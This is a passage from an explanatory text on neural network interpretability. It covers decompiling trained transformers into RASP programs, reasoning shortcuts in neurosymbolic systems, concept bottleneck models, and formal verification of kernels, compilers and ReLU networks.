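a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
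logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty brackets in the first line mean every position counts equally, so a1 holds each letter's share. For "banana", that is 3/6 for "a", 2/6 for "n" and 1/6 for "b". The second line uses each letter's share as its score, and the third turns the scores into probabilities, so the most common letter, "a", gets the highest probability. Huang and colleagues recovered this program, apart from special handling of the markers at the start and end of the text, from a network they had trained in the usual way.

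### Why the exact program is so long

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and a small network that works on each position separately. Every layer adds its results to a running total. Huang and colleagues split this total into its contributions and give each its own variable. One variable might hold the token that a particular head fetched in the first layer.

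Layer normalisation makes this harder. At several points, the transformer divides its activity by a measure of how spread out that activity is. The divisor depends on all the contributions together, so we can't work out the effect of one contribution alone. The researchers therefore assume they can replace the changing divisor with a constant. They prove that if this replacement doesn't change the network's outputs, the resulting program computes exactly the same function as the network. In practice, they accept a small difference. They cite work by Baroni and colleagues, who adapted trained language models to run without the changing divisor and lost little performance.

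The number of variables grows quickly with depth. Suppose each layer has four heads. At the start there are two variables, and each head can copy either one to a new position, which adds eight and makes ten. The small network can then produce a transformed version of each, which makes twenty. Every further layer multiplies the number by ten, so there are 2,000 variables before the fourth layer. Since a head's attention can depend on any pair of variables, each of the fourth layer's four heads needs four million select lines, one for each pair.

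This explains most of the 16,201,616 lines in the exact program for one of their four-layer networks. A one-layer network with the same number of heads needs 56 lines. By the same formula, the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, would need more than 10^32 lines.

### Shortening the program

The researchers avoid writing out the full program. They first remove connections between whole components, then split the remaining connections into individual routes and remove some of those. To choose what to remove, they train a switch for each connection, with one penalty for changing the network's outputs and another for leaving switches on. When a switch is off, a constant replaces the connection's signal. For the task of finding the most frequent letter, the 56-line and 16-million-line programs both shrank to the same three lines.

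The remaining lines contain tables of learned numbers. The researchers tried to replace each table or function with a simple operation from a library, such as "same token", "previous position" or "every third position". They kept the replacement if the program still agreed with the network often enough. This worked for 34% of the select operations, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the element-wise ones.

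For the rest, people have to inspect the numbers, even when the program is very short. The recovered program for sorting a list has only five lines, but the first line refers to a table with more than 22,000 entries. The researchers could interpret the table because it has a visible pattern. The highest scores go to numbers slightly larger than the current one, which is how the program finds the next number in order.

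Huang and colleagues measure match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that counted in training. This is fairly strict, since if the two differ on one number in a copied list of 100, the whole input counts as a failure. They call a decompilation successful if match accuracy reaches 90%, and they pick the shortest program that reaches it. They say they chose this threshold by common sense. Replacing tables afterwards can lower match accuracy. Two of the finished programs, for counting and for three interleaved majority votes, agreed with their networks on only 86% and 80% of inputs.

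### Reading a recovered program

One network learned to copy a list in which no number appears twice. Given 14, 23, 6, 9 and a separator, it should write 14, 23, 6, 9 and an end marker. It has two layers with one head each. Suppose it has already written 14 and 23, so the next number should be 6. The recovered program works as follows:

1. **Select the previous position.** Every position points to the one before it.
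2. **Store the token found there as a1.** In the original list, a1 is 23 at the position of the 6, and 6 at the position of the 9.
3. **Select positions where a1 equals the current token.** The current token is 23, so this selects the position of the original 6.
4. **Store the token found there as a2.** This is 6.
5. **Give a2 a high score as the next token.**
6. **Add a constant score that favours the end marker.** It is too small to matter while there is a number to copy.
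7. **Turn the scores into probabilities.** The most likely next token is 6.

Line 3 must treat the separator specially so that copying begins with the first number. After the network writes the last number, line 3 leads to the separator, which isn't a number to copy, so the network writes the end marker.

We can predict from these lines that the program would fail if numbers repeated. In the list 5, 7, 5, 9, 7 and 9 both follow a 5, so lines 3 and 4 would mix them. Huang and colleagues also trained networks on lists where single numbers could repeat but pairs could not, and the recovered programs match the last two tokens instead of just the last one.

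The name a1 is as uninformative as the names McDermott wanted, but a reader can work out what a1 holds because the program defines it in terms of tokens and positions. The short rule about green pixels in the second chapter had the same advantage.

Another recovered program, for brackets nested at most four deep, avoids the mistake of the network in the previous chapter, which averaged a bracket signal that became weaker in longer lists. This program also averages, but it compares the result with the start marker's share of the tokens. The marker appears exactly once, so three opening brackets, one closing bracket and the marker make five tokens. The opening brackets exceed the closing ones by 2/5, which is twice the marker's 1/5, so the depth is two. In a longer text both shares shrink together, so the comparison still works.

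The program a network implements can also change during training while its performance stays about the same. In the task with unique pairs, an early version of the network compared two tokens separately and added the scores. After further training, it combined three tokens into one representation, then compared these representations. An explanation of the early version would have been out of date, and testing the network's answers would not have revealed this.

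### Where decompilation worked

The researchers trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They expected decompilation to work mainly for networks that could handle the longer inputs, because a short RASP program does the same thing for inputs of any length.

| Type of task | Tasks | Network handled longer inputs | Of those, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
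| Algorithms | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 |

Among the algorithms, decompilation worked for sorting, counting, three versions of copying, and three versions of finding the most common symbol. It failed for copying lists with unrestricted repeats, binary addition, and deciding whether the number of 1s is even. In the formal language tasks, the network had to list which symbols could come next in a pattern, such as a sequence of nested brackets. Decompilation failed for all six tasks where no network handled longer inputs well.

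These results support the expectation, but the five other failures are harder to explain. Those networks were 100% accurate at every length, yet the researchers couldn't replace layer normalisation with a constant. One of them recognised brackets nested up to three deep, although decompilation worked for depths of two, four and twelve. Such a network might still match a short program in a form that the method can't find. According to theory, a closely related version of RASP can't express one of the five languages, and Huang and colleagues suggest that their test may have been too easy to reveal that network's mistakes.

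Accuracy on familiar inputs did not guarantee that a network could be rewritten as a program either. Six networks were at least 99.4% accurate at the training lengths but did badly on the longest inputs. The researchers found programs that matched at the training lengths for only three of the six.

Whether a network can be turned into a program also depends on chance. The researchers trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithms, changing only the random starting point. All ten sorting networks could be turned into programs, but only one of the ten counting networks could. The successful networks for a task usually produced only a few different programs, and those trained to find the most frequent letter all produced the same one.

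### Compiling programs into transformers

Translating a program into a neural network is easier than the reverse. Tracr, the compiler from the first chapter, turns a RASP program into transformer weights. For the copying program, lines 1 and 2 would become an attention head in one layer, and lines 3 and 4 a head in the next.

Compiled networks are useful for testing interpretability methods because researchers know which program each one runs. If a method can't recover that program, we have little reason to trust it on a trained network. Huang and colleagues cite several attempts to recover programs from Tracr's networks. The six handmade transformers in Sun and Toneva's experiment also came from RASP programs, so the researchers could check that their measure gave higher scores to networks with similar algorithms.

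However, passing such a test is only weak evidence that a method will work on trained networks. A compiler can give each variable its own part of the network, while training may spread a variable across many neurons that also do other things. Huang and colleagues therefore used ordinary trained networks, which makes their successes more informative, but they had no known correct programs to compare their results with.

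### Copying the outputs or recovering the computation?

A simpler approach uses only the network's inputs and outputs. In 2017, Osbert Bastani, Carolyn Kim and Hamsa Bastani described a way to fit a decision tree to any trained model. They estimate what typical inputs look like, generate new ones, record the model's answers and grow a tree that reproduces them. Trees learned from a fixed dataset often run short of examples. If 1,000 records split evenly at every question, only about one is left on each branch after ten questions. This method avoids the shortage because the model can label as many new inputs as needed.

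The tree describes the network's behaviour but not necessarily its method. Fitting a tree to the second loan network can produce the lender's tree from the first chapter. That tree gives the same decision as the network for all eight applicants but, like the lender's rules, misdescribes how the network reaches its decisions.

Popular methods for explaining single decisions have the same limitation. One of them, LIME, fits a simple weighted sum to a model's outputs for inputs close to the case in question. Sawant and Krejčí point out that such methods show how the output responds to the inputs but don't reveal the internal mechanism. However, a fitted tree can replace the network. The tree's steps then produce the decisions, and people can try to prove things about it, as a later chapter discusses.

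A tree can mislead even as a description of the network's behaviour. If it agrees with the network for 99% of applicants, the remaining 1% could include everyone in a small group that an auditor cares about.

In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Eric Michaud and colleagues (2024) train small recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and update an internal state, and then search for a simple encoding in that state. Suppose a network reads 0s and 1s and its state always falls into one of two clusters. If reading a 1 switches the cluster and reading a 0 doesn't, the method can write a Python program with one yes/no variable for whether the count of 1s so far is odd. The method found working programs for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks.

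Unlike a fitted tree, this program recovers what the network stores between steps. But the rule for updating the variable comes from fitting a short formula to the table, so it may not resemble the arithmetic the network uses.

Huang and colleagues get closer to the computation, because they start with an exact translation and each remaining line corresponds to a part of the network. If the shortened program still gives the right answers, those parts are sufficient to produce them, but the network may also use others. If a network has two separate routes to the same answer, pruning may remove one, and the program will describe only the other. They also train the constants and refit some of the functions to preserve the outputs, so some of the program's agreement with the network may come from imitation.

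### How large are the networks?

The largest network that Huang and colleagues decompiled finds the most frequent letter. It has roughly three million weights, with four layers and four heads in each layer, and represents each token with 256 numbers. The most complicated finished program, for the three interleaved votes, has about 20 lines. The tasks use at most about 150 symbols, and every network follows the design of GPT-2, including a way of representing positions that most newer language models don't use.

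Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training data cover so much grammar and factual knowledge. They are more hopeful about individual procedures. Other researchers have found the copying mechanism from the seven-line program inside real language models and call it an induction head. It may be possible to extract other short programs from such models one at a time, but Huang and colleagues have not yet tried.

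## Does adding a logical layer make a network interpretable?

Developers can write a program first and train a network to supply its inputs, instead of searching for a program inside a trained network. In the resulting neurosymbolic system, the network produces symbols and a logical component applies rules to them. Developers hope to get readable rules without having to write rules about pixels. The design resembles Harnad's proposal that neural networks could connect a logical system's basic symbols to the world.

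### From two images to a sum

A common test task is to add two handwritten digits. Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5, both rather untidy. The network processes each image separately and outputs a probability for every digit. Here only two digits get more than zero:

| Image | Probability of 3 | Probability of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The logical component has one rule, that the answer is the first digit plus the second. DeepProbLog, a neurosymbolic programming language, finds the probability of an answer by adding up the probabilities of all the digit pairs that give it. Two pairs give 8:

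- A 3 followed by a 5 has probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.
- A 5 followed by a 3 has probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

The probability of 8 is therefore 0.56. The alternatives are 6, from two 3s (0.32), and 10, from two 5s (0.12), so the system outputs 8.

We can trace everything that happens after the network outputs its probabilities. We can also change a symbol and see the effect. If we tell the system that the first image is definitely a 3, the probability of 8 rises to 0.6 and 10 becomes impossible. But the rule doesn't explain why the network gave the first image a 0.8 chance of being a 3. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, note that such a trace is faithful to the symbolic computation but doesn't explain how the network produces the symbols. They suggest explaining that part with methods like the circuit tracing in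 the sixth chapter, whose difficulties apply here too.

Some designs leave even less to trace. Semantic Loss, for example, uses the logic only as a penalty during training. The trained network outputs both the symbols and the answer, and nothing guarantees that the answer follows from the symbols.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

Labelling every symbol takes a lot of work, so the training data for such systems usually contain only the images and the correct sums. Training adjusts the network to make the correct sums more likely. The network may learn a reasoning shortcut instead of the digits, which means its answers are correct but its symbols have unintended meanings.

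Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, describe a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Its network could output "red light" for both. The car would still stop whenever it should, so training would not correct the mistake. Now suppose that developers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians:

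| On the road | Symbol from the network | Ordinary car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light only | Red light | Stops, correctly | Goes, correctly |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stops, correctly | Goes, wrongly |
| Neither | None | Goes, correctly | Goes, correctly |

Both sets of rules are correct and human-readable. But anyone who asks why the ordinary car stopped for a pedestrian will get an accurate trace of the computation that shows a nonexistent red light as the reason.

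This is McDermott's problem with names, except that here a training procedure gives the symbols their meanings without regard to their names. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the subject, warns that people will probably assume the names and meanings match, because they do in ordinary logic programming. Even a network that recognises every digit might store the left digit under the name for the right one, and vice versa. The swap wouldn't affect addition, but it would give the result of a subtraction the wrong sign.

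### Why a perfect score can't reveal the mistake

Three of the four combinations of "pedestrian" and "red light" mean stop, so the label "stop" doesn't identify which combination is in the image. A network that confuses the two symbols gives the same answers as a correct one on every possible image, so training on more images won't correct the confusion and testing on new ones won't reveal it. Marconato and colleagues review a general proof that if the rules allow different symbols to lead to the same answer, and the network is flexible enough, even unlimited data can't single out the intended meanings. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) explains that ordinary training can't escape a shortcut either, because the shortcut already gets the best possible score.

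A network can also satisfy a rule trivially. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes this kind of shortcut from giving a symbol another meaning. A network can comply with "if there is a pedestrian, stop" by never reporting a pedestrian. Marra and colleagues give a similar example with three images of digits, where the only rule is that the first two digits add up to the third. A network that cannot recognise any digits can obey this rule perfectly by calling every image zero, since 0 + 0 = 0.

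In the original task, the training data include the correct sums, which can be enough to make the network identify each digit correctly. Suppose the network processes each image separately, treats all images of the same digit alike, and trains on every pair of digits. Two images of a 4 must add up to 8, so the network has to label each of them 4. The same reasoning applies to the other nine digits.

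However, the argument depends on the rule. If the task is to say whether two binary digits differ, a network can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still always be right. The 2026 paper *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* traces shortcuts to such symmetries in the rules, and also finds them in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. For example, if a network's only rules state which day of the week follows which, it can mistake Monday for Tuesday, Tuesday for Wednesday and so on without breaking any of them.

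### How often do networks take shortcuts?

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neurosymbolic system to add two digits, using every possible pair. When one network could look at both images together, between 83% and 100% of the systems with near-perfect answers learned a shortcut. For example, such a network can report a 0 and a 7 for any two images whose digits add up to 7. When the network had to process the images separately, none of the systems learned a shortcut.

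Processing the images separately was no longer enough when the researchers trained on only 16 of the 100 pairs, each with two even digits or two odd ones. An even pair and an odd pair can have the same sum, as 4 + 8 and 3 + 9 do, so a network could swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get the sums right. Performance was measured with an F1 score, which counts both missed cases and false reports and is 100 for a perfect result. The three kinds of system averaged between 85 and 99 for the sums but below 1 for the digits. Random guessing would get about a tenth of the digits right, so these networks had learned consistent but wrong meanings.

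The researchers also tested DeepProbLog on real driving scenes with 21 yes/no symbols, such as whether the road is clear. It scored 71 for choosing actions and 39 for recognising the symbols. Shortcuts only partly explain this gap, because some symbols are hard to recognise. Even a network trained directly on the correct symbols scored only 60 on them, so it is fairer to compare 39 with 60 than with 71.

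These are benchmark tasks, some designed to allow shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues accept that it is hard to say how common shortcuts are in real applications. They also note that a shortcut is harmless if people only want correct answers to the task the system was trained on. It matters when someone reuses the symbols for another task or relies on them as an explanation.

### Concept bottleneck models

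Developers can avoid much of this ambiguity by labelling the symbols. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that first predict concepts that people have chosen and labelled, then use those predictions to produce the answer. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the answer is the severity of the arthritis. The second step doesn't have to use logic, but the concepts play the same role as the symbols in a neurosymbolic system.

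A doctor who disagrees with the model's value for a concept can overwrite it and let the model recalculate the answer. On the X-ray task, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in the severity grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But corrections didn't help a version trained with much more weight on the final answer than on the concepts. The researchers concluded that a model's accuracy on concepts and answers isn't enough to predict how well corrections will work.

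One reason is that a concept's value can carry information unrelated to the concept, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a network gives "narrowed joint" a value of 0.81 for men and 0.82 for women. The second step could use the last decimal place to infer the patient's sex. A doctor who changes the value to 1 removes that information, so even an accurate correction could make the answer worse.

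*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that models which rely more on their concepts improve more when those concepts are corrected and get worse by more when they are made incorrect. If deliberately false concepts barely affect a model's answer, the answer probably comes from something else. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests models on artificial robots and leaves one relevant concept, foot shape, off the list of concepts. One type of model represents each concept as a list of numbers instead of a single value. A simple classifier trained on those numbers could identify the foot shapes of robots with unfamiliar feet 99% of the time. The model made little use of this information, so finding leaked information doesn't prove that it affects the answers.

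Researchers can penalise a network for putting extra information into its concepts. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that, with such a penalty, accuracy rose steadily as more of the concept predictions were replaced with correct values. This suggests that people could safely correct such a model a little at a time, although the corrections in the study were simulated.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a written caption as the bottleneck. The researchers added one phrase typical of the correct class to the caption of each image from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 points. The caption therefore affects the answer, but the researchers needed to know the correct class to choose the phrase, so the experiment doesn't show how much a person could improve the answers without that knowledge.

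### Getting the symbols right

Labels for the symbols also help in neurosymbolic systems, though not always by themselves. When Marconato and colleagues added some digit labels to the task with 16 pairs, the digit score stayed below 1 for two of the three kinds of system and reached only 22 for the third. When they also penalized the systems for using only a few of the available symbols, the scores rose to 88, 99 and 42. On the driving scenes, labels raised DeepProbLog's symbol score from 39 to 61, about the same as with direct training, but its action score fell from 71 to 68. The labels didn't help with left turns, where many of them were wrong.

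A few labels may be enough if the network can generalise from them. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports fewer shortcuts on a digit task after labelling one image per digit, and better symbols on the driving scenes. Labelling an image as a 4 rules out any scheme that treats it as a 9, even if the scheme still gives correct sums. But generalising from that label depends on other 4s looking more like the labelled one than like other digits, and pedestrians vary in appearance much more than 4s do.

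Extra constraints can work without any labels. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of system on three pairs of digits. The digit score was about zero for all three when they trained with only the sums, between 38 and 78 with only the products, and at least 98 with both. If two digits have a sum of 5 and a product of 6, they must be 2 and 3, whereas a sum of 5 alone could also mean 1 and 4. Similarly, in the driving example, a network also trained on the ambulance's rules could no longer treat pedestrians as red lights. It is difficult to find a second task that uses the same symbols and separates the ones a network could confuse on the first task.

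When nobody can remove the ambiguity, a system can still report it. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) mentions a method called BEARS, which combines several networks trained to disagree about the symbols. If some networks output "pedestrian" and others "red light" for the same image, the rules and data probably don't determine which is right.

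People can also correct symbols while the system runs, but a shortcut makes this risky. Suppose the car stops for a pedestrian and reports a red light. If a supervisor sees no red light and deletes that symbol, the car will go unless they also add the missing pedestrian. Corrections also take time, so *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) proposes storing each one and reusing it on similar inputs.

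### Asking a general-purpose model for the symbols

Large pretrained models can also supply the symbols. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, prompted models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash to identify the symbols, then passed these to an ordinary program. The names matter here because a prompted model uses them to determine what to identify. Renaming "pedestrian" to G41 would remove that information, though it wouldn't change what a network trained only on stop and go learns.

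The best prompted model beat the best specially trained system on two of five tasks, by 39 percentage points on family relationships in short texts and by 15 on questions about pictures of simple objects. It was worse by 11 points at adding five digits, 25 at handwritten arithmetic and 31 at identifying leaves. The prompted models were also less sensitive to slight noise in the images, which reduced accuracy on handwritten arithmetic by 6 points with prompting and 21 with special training. The prompted models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may have narrowed the remaining gaps.

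The researchers looked at cases where a trained system called Scallop was right and Gemini was wrong. Scallop had the correct symbols in none of these cases for family relationships, 14% for the pictures and 16% for the leaves. In one case, the program couldn't reach the answer from the true facts, but it got the right answer after Scallop's network produced the false fact that Benjamin was Timothy's son. These percentages don't show how often Scallop took shortcuts overall, because the researchers selected cases where its advantage was likely to come from a shortcut. The leaf percentage also relies on people's judgments, and people often disagreed about what the images showed.

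Prompting avoids the need for training, but the network that supplies the symbols is now far larger and no easier to interpret. It may also introduce its own errors about what the symbols mean. In *Measuring What Matters*, correcting concepts usually helped when the list of concepts was good, but could reduce accuracy when software had generated the list.

### When is such a system interpretable?

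Marra and colleagues say that neurosymbolic systems can typically count as interpretable by design, provided that the symbolic reasoning has bounded complexity and the symbols mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts.

Even addition can fail the complexity condition. Five images of single digits have 100,000 possible readings, and 6,000 of them add up to 22. DeepProbLog's probability for 22 is therefore the sum of 6,000 products, too many to check by hand. A person can still look at the most likely reading, but that is only part of the calculation. Shared meaning is harder to establish, because checking the rules and the answers isn't enough and someone has to compare the symbols with the images.

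Some advocates make stronger claims. In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) argues that AI systems should have internal checkpoints that people can understand and change before the system acts, and proposes neurosymbolic models as the way to build them. Yang calls a symbolic system's representations "human-understandable by construction". But reasoning shortcuts show that a designer can't guarantee what a symbol means in the way they can guarantee that changing it will affect the answer.

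Yang's example is a customer service system that calculates a refund, where staff can inspect the amount before the company pays it. This is a good place for a checkpoint because the payment determines what "refund amount" means. Nothing comparable determines the meaning of an earlier symbol such as "the product was faulty". Yang also concedes that nobody knows how to build a set of symbols as broad as a language model's knowledge, and cites Cyc as a warning.

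Other advocates have networks learn the rules. In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) built networks out of "and", "or" and "not" operations. One network, trained on finished games of noughts and crosses, recovered the exact rules for a win. Its structure is impressively readable, but its inputs were the nine squares of the board, whose meanings were already known. The inputs from the medical and industrial tables that the researchers used also had known meanings.

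*Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) shows how to extract learned rules from a network without loss of accuracy. Its networks treat "and" as the smaller of two values and "or" as the larger. With inputs of 0.7 and 0.6, "and" gives 0.6, which rounds to true, the same result as rounding the inputs first. Many other systems multiply the values, which gives 0.42 and rounds to false. The extracted rules therefore match the rule-learning part of the network exactly, unlike most of the decompiled programs in the previous chapter.

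Bizzaro and Daniele also connect their rules to an image-processing network and train the two together. Their guarantee covers the rules but not the symbols that the image network supplies. Marconato and colleagues expect shortcuts to affect systems that learn both symbols and rules, since an error in a symbol can then cancel out an error in a rule. For example, a car's network could label red lights "green" and green lights "red", and learn to stop at "green". Anyone reading that rule would notice the mistake, but only because they already know how traffic lights work.

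## What can be proved about each kind of system?

A formal proof about a working system always covers only some parts of it, as Bizzaro and Daniele's guarantee does. People have to trust the rest or check it in another way.

### A kernel with a proof

Some of the most thorough proofs are about conventional programs. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel divides a computer's memory and processor time among other programs, so a fault in it can affect everything on the machine. The researchers wrote a specification of what each kernel operation should do, then proved that the code never does anything the specification rules out. So no request from another program can make the kernel crash or overwrite the wrong part of memory.

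The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof has about 200,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 11 person-years, plus another 9 for general tools that other projects could reuse. During the proof, the researchers found 144 bugs in the C code.

Much of the work in such a proof is finding invariants, facts that remain true after every operation. One invariant might be that every block of memory in use has an entry in the kernel's records. The researchers could supply these facts because they had designed the kernel and knew why it was supposed to work. A computer then checked every step of the proof.

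The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler (the program that translates C into machine instructions) and about 600 lines of low-level code were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler, but not the hardware. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that let one program infer another's data from differences in timing. The proof doesn't cover how long instructions take, so it remained valid but didn't rule out such leaks.

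Tests of C compilers provide unusually direct evidence that a proof reduces errors in the parts of a program it covers. Xavier Leroy and colleagues built a C compiler called CompCert and proved that most of its stages preserve the meaning of a program. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and several ordinary compilers on randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs in total. The few bugs in CompCert were in parts that the proof didn't cover, and they found no wrong translations in the verified stages after about six years of processor time.

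Because of the cost, people usually verify only the most important parts of a system. For example, the developers of CICS, a large business system often cited as a success for formal methods, applied formal techniques to only about a tenth of it, according to a 1995 article quoted in MIRI's summary of the common view.

### Is logic always checkable?

The statements in a logic-based system have exact meanings, but checking the system can still be hard. It usually means determining whether the statements entail a conclusion, that is, whether the conclusion is true in every situation where all the statements are true. How hard this is depends on the logical language.

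Propositional logic joins true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not". We can always check whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises by trying every combination of truth values, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra statement. This problem, called entailment, is coNP-complete, as is checking a sufficient reason for a neural network. Even so, solvers can often handle very large practical entailment problems.

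First-order logic can also state that something is true of all objects or of some object. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can always decide whether a conclusion in this language follows from its premises. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if the conclusion follows, but may never end if it doesn't.

Suppose a database of borrowers contains these three rules:

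1. Everyone has a guarantor.
2. If A guarantees B and B guarantees C, then A guarantees C.
3. Nobody guarantees themselves.

To check whether it follows that Ann guarantees Bob, a simple program might assume that she doesn't and look for a contradiction. It introduces a guarantor for Bob, then a guarantor for that person, and so on. It can never reuse an earlier person, because a loop would make someone their own guarantor by rule 2, so it adds people forever without finding a contradiction. A person can see that the conclusion doesn't follow, and a better program could recognise this pattern, but Church and Turing's result means that every program will miss some other cases where a conclusion doesn't follow.

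We can make checking easy by restricting the language. In the lender's original policy, each rule has conditions joined by "and" and leads to one conclusion. For such rules, a program can start from the known facts and keep adding the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are met until nothing new follows. This takes time roughly proportional to the total length of the rules.

The restriction also makes it easy to prove things about every applicant. If no rule has "not" among its conditions, an additional favourable fact can never lose someone a loan. To prove that nobody without a steady income gets a loan, we only need to test the applicant who has every fact except a steady income. If that applicant doesn't get a loan, neither does anyone else without a steady income. If the rules use 40 facts, this one test covers more than half a trillion possible applicants. The shortcut fails if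 we allow conditions such as "not recently bankrupt".

A logical system can be easier or harder to check than a network. Ordinary programs have the same problem as first-order logic, since Turing also proved that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will stop. A ReLU network always stops after a fixed number of steps. If the specification uses only weighted sums and numerical bounds, a computer can in principle always determine whether the network meets it.

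### What researchers try to prove about networks

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the standard form of the question. We choose a region of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, then try to show that no input in the region produces an unsafe output. For example, the region might contain every image that differs from a photograph by at most one brightness level per pixel, and the unsafe outputs might be all the wrong labels.

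*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Strictly, this result applies to the search for an input that breaks the property. Such a failure is easy to confirm if we know which units are on and which are off, because the rest of the calculation is then a weighted sum, as the chapter on decompilation explained. A computer can quickly check whether any input produces that pattern of units and breaks the property.

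Finding the right pattern is hard because networks can encode any logical formula, as the third chapter explained. For example, if 1 means true and 0 means false, a unit that computes ReLU(x3 − x1 − x2) outputs 1 when the condition "x1 or x2 or not x3" is false and 0 when it is true. We can build one such unit for each condition in a list and add up their outputs. With a few more units to rule out values between 0 and 1, the total can reach 0 only if some assignment satisfies every condition. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

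### Bounds and splitting

The small network from the chapter on decompilation, which measures the gap between two numbers, shows how a proof works. Its output is

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

where a and b are between 0 and 1. Suppose we want to prove that y is never more than 1.

The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest value at each step. Here a − b is between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output is between 0 and 1, and so is the second's. Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ 2, which isn't good enough. The true maximum is 1, because the units can't both be on, but the method treats them as unrelated.

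This method is sound, meaning the range it calculates always contains every possible output. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) describes such approximations as a technique borrowed from the analysis of ordinary programs. But the method is incomplete, because it can fail to prove something true. For example, it can give the result y ≤ 2 even if the network never outputs 2.

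We can fix this by splitting the region:

- If a is at least b, the second unit outputs 0, so y = a − b, which is at most 1.
- If a is less than b, the first unit outputs 0, so y = b − a, which is also at most 1.

Every input belongs to one of these cases, so the proof is complete.

Splitting takes much more computation when there are many units. If a network adds up the gaps for n separate pairs of numbers, splitting on the sign of every gap gives 2^n cases. Ten pairs give 1,024 cases, and 20 give over a million. We could save work here by treating each pair separately, but the units of a trained network usually affect one another. Katz and colleagues studied networks with 300 ReLU units, which could in principle require 2^300 cases, or about 10^90.

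Their program, Reluplex, avoids most of these splits. It gives each unit one variable for its value before the ReLU and another for its value after it, and temporarily allows pairs of values that the ReLU could not produce. It then fixes these violations one at a time, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only when it has to. Many units do not matter for the property, which greatly reduces the search.

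Most of the best current tools start with better bounds. If z is between −1 and 1, then ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

The a and b terms cancel, so this proves the property without splitting. Such bounds are rarely exact in larger networks, so the tools calculate them first and then split the cases that remain unresolved.

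### How far the tools have come

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

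Its results varied a lot between types of network:

| Network | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Medium image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
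| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |

The number of parameters doesn't predict the result well. Some of the questions about the 138-million-parameter network were easy, such as whether changing a single pixel could change the label. The vision transformers were over a thousand times smaller, but their attention mechanism involves more complicated operations than weighted sums and ReLUs. The set of questions about them also left out any that a basic method could answer.

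The overall figure of 94% is therefore not an estimate of how often verification would succeed in practice. Tool developers, including the winning team, propose many of the questions and can adjust their tools for each set. Most of the image questions also cover very small changes. For the vision transformers, each pixel could change by at most one brightness level out of 255. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) observed that most research up to then had been about robustness to small changes in images. The competition now also covers power grids, aircraft maintenance and the stability of a simulated drone.

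Training a network to be easier to verify can help, but it lowers accuracy. Researchers trained image classifiers in this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. The standard version labelled 57% of unaltered pictures correctly. For 35% of pictures, the researchers could prove that the label was correct and would stay the same if each pixel changed by up to 8 levels. Ordinary networks label well over 95% of the unaltered pictures correctly, but without such a guarantee.

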